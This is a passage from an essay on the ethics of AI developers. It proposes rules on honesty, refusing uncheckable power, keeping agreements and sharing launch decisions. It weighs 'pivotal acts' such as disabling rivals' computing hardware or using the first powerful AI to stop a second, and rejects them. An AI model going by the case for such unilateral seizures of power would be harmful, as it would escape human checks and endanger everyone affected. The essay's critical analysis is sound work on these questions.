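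A developer can partly avoid this difficulty by doing its critical thinking early. It can choose its rules when no launch is expected, with help from people who have nothing to gain, and then follow them under pressure. If a rule proves unsuitable, the developer can revise it by the same slow process.

Another objection is that someone who knows her principles are only tools will be less committed to them. This is true of some people, but most of us know that promises are useful and still feel bound by ours. Because some people would become less committed, a developer shouldn't present its rules to staff as rough guides that clever people may eventually stop following.

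### Four rules for a developer

The curse, bias and the need for trust are all reasons to be honest about risk. Outsiders can correct a developer's mistakes only if they know what it really believes and how good its evidence is. Saunders ranks kinds of evidence from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible here, down to "vibes". Near the middle is the case where a system behaved dangerously and its developers understood and fixed the problem in depth. Below that is the case where they patched the problem without understanding its cause, which he considers unacceptable when a catastrophe is possible. A developer that announces "we fixed it" should say which kind of fix it made.

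Honesty doesn't require publishing everything, such as the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out and printed in the late 1970s to oppose nuclear secrecy. A developer can decline to answer a question about a dangerous discovery. Christiano would lie if refusing to answer would itself reveal a secret. A developer should be stricter about honesty with regulators, because they can't distinguish its well-meant lies from other lies.

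A developer should also refuse to seize power that nobody else could check or take back, even for good ends. If its leaders are wrong about their own motives, no one can correct them afterwards. They may also lose the power to someone else. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic project by warning President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible. By 1945 Szilard was petitioning President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using it, but the petition never reached Truman.

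The third rule is to keep agreements. A new estimate that favours breaking an agreement may just be the most optimistic of many, and acting on it would make later agreements harder to reach. Conditions can change, so sensible parties agree in advance when each side may leave.

Finally, a developer should share the decision to launch. During the Manhattan Project, the American government hid the project from most of Congress. Saunders would allow such secrecy only in response to a specific threat backed by intelligence, and he would ideally involve the public and people in other countries. A developer worried about leaks can ask outsiders about hypothetical cases well in advance, such as whether it should ever launch a system with a 5% risk. Sharing the decision takes time and may bring in people with their own biases, but biases do much less damage when they are independent than when everyone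 has the same ones.

### The case for a single drastic act

Some people who fear advanced AI think these rules would fail when they matter most. If one reckless developer can destroy the world, and governments can't agree to stop it, perhaps whoever can end the danger should do so alone. Writers on AI safety sometimes call this a "pivotal act". It might mean disabling everyone else's computing hardware, or using the first powerful AI to prevent anyone from building a second.

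In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues defend a more cautious version of the idea. They want drastic measures to be available if a failure to coordinate would otherwise lead to global catastrophe. Such measures might include intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order. They don't say that a company should take these measures.

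The argument has force. If catastrophe really were certain without the act, a consequentialist would find it hard to justify keeping a rule. But no developer will ever be certain of that. Suppose someone rates the present at 90 and expects the rival to build otherwise, which is worth 70. A drastic act would preserve the present if it succeeded, but failure might start a war or a hurried launch, worth 20. If q is the chance of success:

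90 × q + 20 × (1 − q) > 70

q > 71%

She would need to be at least 71% confident in a plan that nobody has tried and that she can't openly test. She should also lower her confidence to allow for the curse and for the appeal of being the person who saves the world. The example developer has no reason to act even if success is guaranteed, because it prefers a launch by the rival to no launch at all.

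Merely planning to disarm everyone else may be dangerous. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023) argues that states might attack data centres to prevent even a perfectly controlled AGI, because its owner could impose values on them that they reject. A developer known to be planning this would give those states a strong reason to attack first, and would give rivals a reason to speed up their own work.

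Governments have sometimes used sabotage to delay dangerous technology. Allied agents damaged the production of heavy water in occupied Norway, which Germany could have used for a bomb, and the computer worm Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear programme. Saunders can imagine similar acts against a reckless AI project, but he wouldn't condone any today, and he would never condone one by anyone other than a government. Governments can be wrong too, and national governments are also subject to the unilateralist's curse. But voters can remove an elected government, and several governments can agree beforehand on what would justify force. Such an agreement would provide most of what Bostrom and colleagues want from drastic measures, without leaving the choice to whichever company is most alarmed.

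### Asking for consent

Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with his family as a bridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does ask first. Häggström points out that Sam Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he believes OpenAI's releases put at risk.

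A good result might not excuse launching AGI without asking the people it affects. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* compares this to drugging a short-sighted stranger in an alley and correcting her eyesight while she is unconscious. She would have a complaint even if the operation went perfectly. Many consequentialists can agree, because they count people's control over their own lives as a good. Even those who count only happiness have reason to worry about how people will react.

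But asking everyone can't mean giving everyone a veto. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, notes that hardly any large project would go ahead if each person could refuse. Even if only one person in a million objected to advanced AI, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement informed consent if some people can't refuse it. A reader of *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* adds that its argument would make industrialisation wrong too, because that also transformed the lives of people who never agreed to it. Few people now wish someone had prevented industrialisation, though it didn't carry a known risk of killing everyone at once.

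Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democratic elections in which the risks of AI are central to the campaign and voters understand them. He says we have none of this at present, although polls suggest that most people in Western countries would like to slow AI development. Collective consent would still be imperfect, because people in Nigeria can't vote in an American election and future generations can't vote at all.

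It would still give a developer information that the developer can't work out alone. The example developer's case for building depends on its rating of 60 for the present. Its engineers may know more than the public about the 15%, but they aren't experts on how much other people value their current lives. If an informed public rated the present at 90, the developer should not build yet. A large survey or an assembly of randomly chosen citizens could provide some evidence of the public's rating much sooner than an election.

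People who bear the risk should also share the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die with everyone else if it went wrong. They suggest compensating people for the risk itself, because nobody can compensate them after an extinction. If the risk is 15% and she has 40 years left to live, she loses six years on average, so fair compensation would have to be worth at least that much to her. Better medicine might provide that, if she could get it. Compensation doesn't replace consent, since she might still have refused the bargain.

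### Whether this is still consequentialism

Critics say that someone who keeps a rule when breaking it would lead to a better outcome has stopped being a consequentialist and worships rules. One answer is rule consequentialism, which says that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. Bostrom and colleagues think those rules would probably include one against acting alone. But in a race, rivals may not accept the rules, and a rule that works well when everyone follows it can work badly when only one company does.

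Others still judge each act by its outcome but deny that people should decide by calculating outcomes each time. *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano, 2013) suggests a theory that recommends whatever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. If the theory recommended betraying a friend's confidence, the friend would never have trusted its followers with a secret. It therefore recommends keeping the secret, entirely because of the consequences of recommending trustworthiness.

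Neither answer shows that following a good rule always leads to the best result. Someone might keep an agreement and cause a disaster that breaking it would have prevented. A consequentialist can claim only that a developer disposed to keep its agreements will produce better results on average, because it would often misjudge when to make an exception.

The harder objection is that being right on average isn't good enough when the stakes are extreme. In the invented example, the company's leaders favoured seizing power 108 times and were right 9 times and wrong 99 times. If each correct seizure did more than 11 times as much good as each mistaken one did harm, they should have acted every time. Preventing human extinction might seem valuable enough to meet that condition.

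But a mistaken seizure of power could also be extremely harmful, since it might start a war or make a bad regime permanent. With extreme stakes on both sides, the factor of 11 is much harder to reach. The same leaders also estimate the stakes, and they have the same reasons to exaggerate them. If believing that the stakes were extreme were enough to suspend the rules, the rules would not restrain the many AI developers who already believe this about their work.

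The developer can still allow for real emergencies by having other people confirm them. Suppose independent reviewers approve 80% of the cases where seizing power really is best, and only 5% of the leaders' mistakes. Of the 108 proposals, they would approve about 12, of which about 7 would be right. An approved proposal would then have a 59% chance of being right, compared with 8% without review. That may still be too low for an act that nobody can undo, but the improvement gives a consequentialist good reason to treat sharing the decision as the last rule to break.
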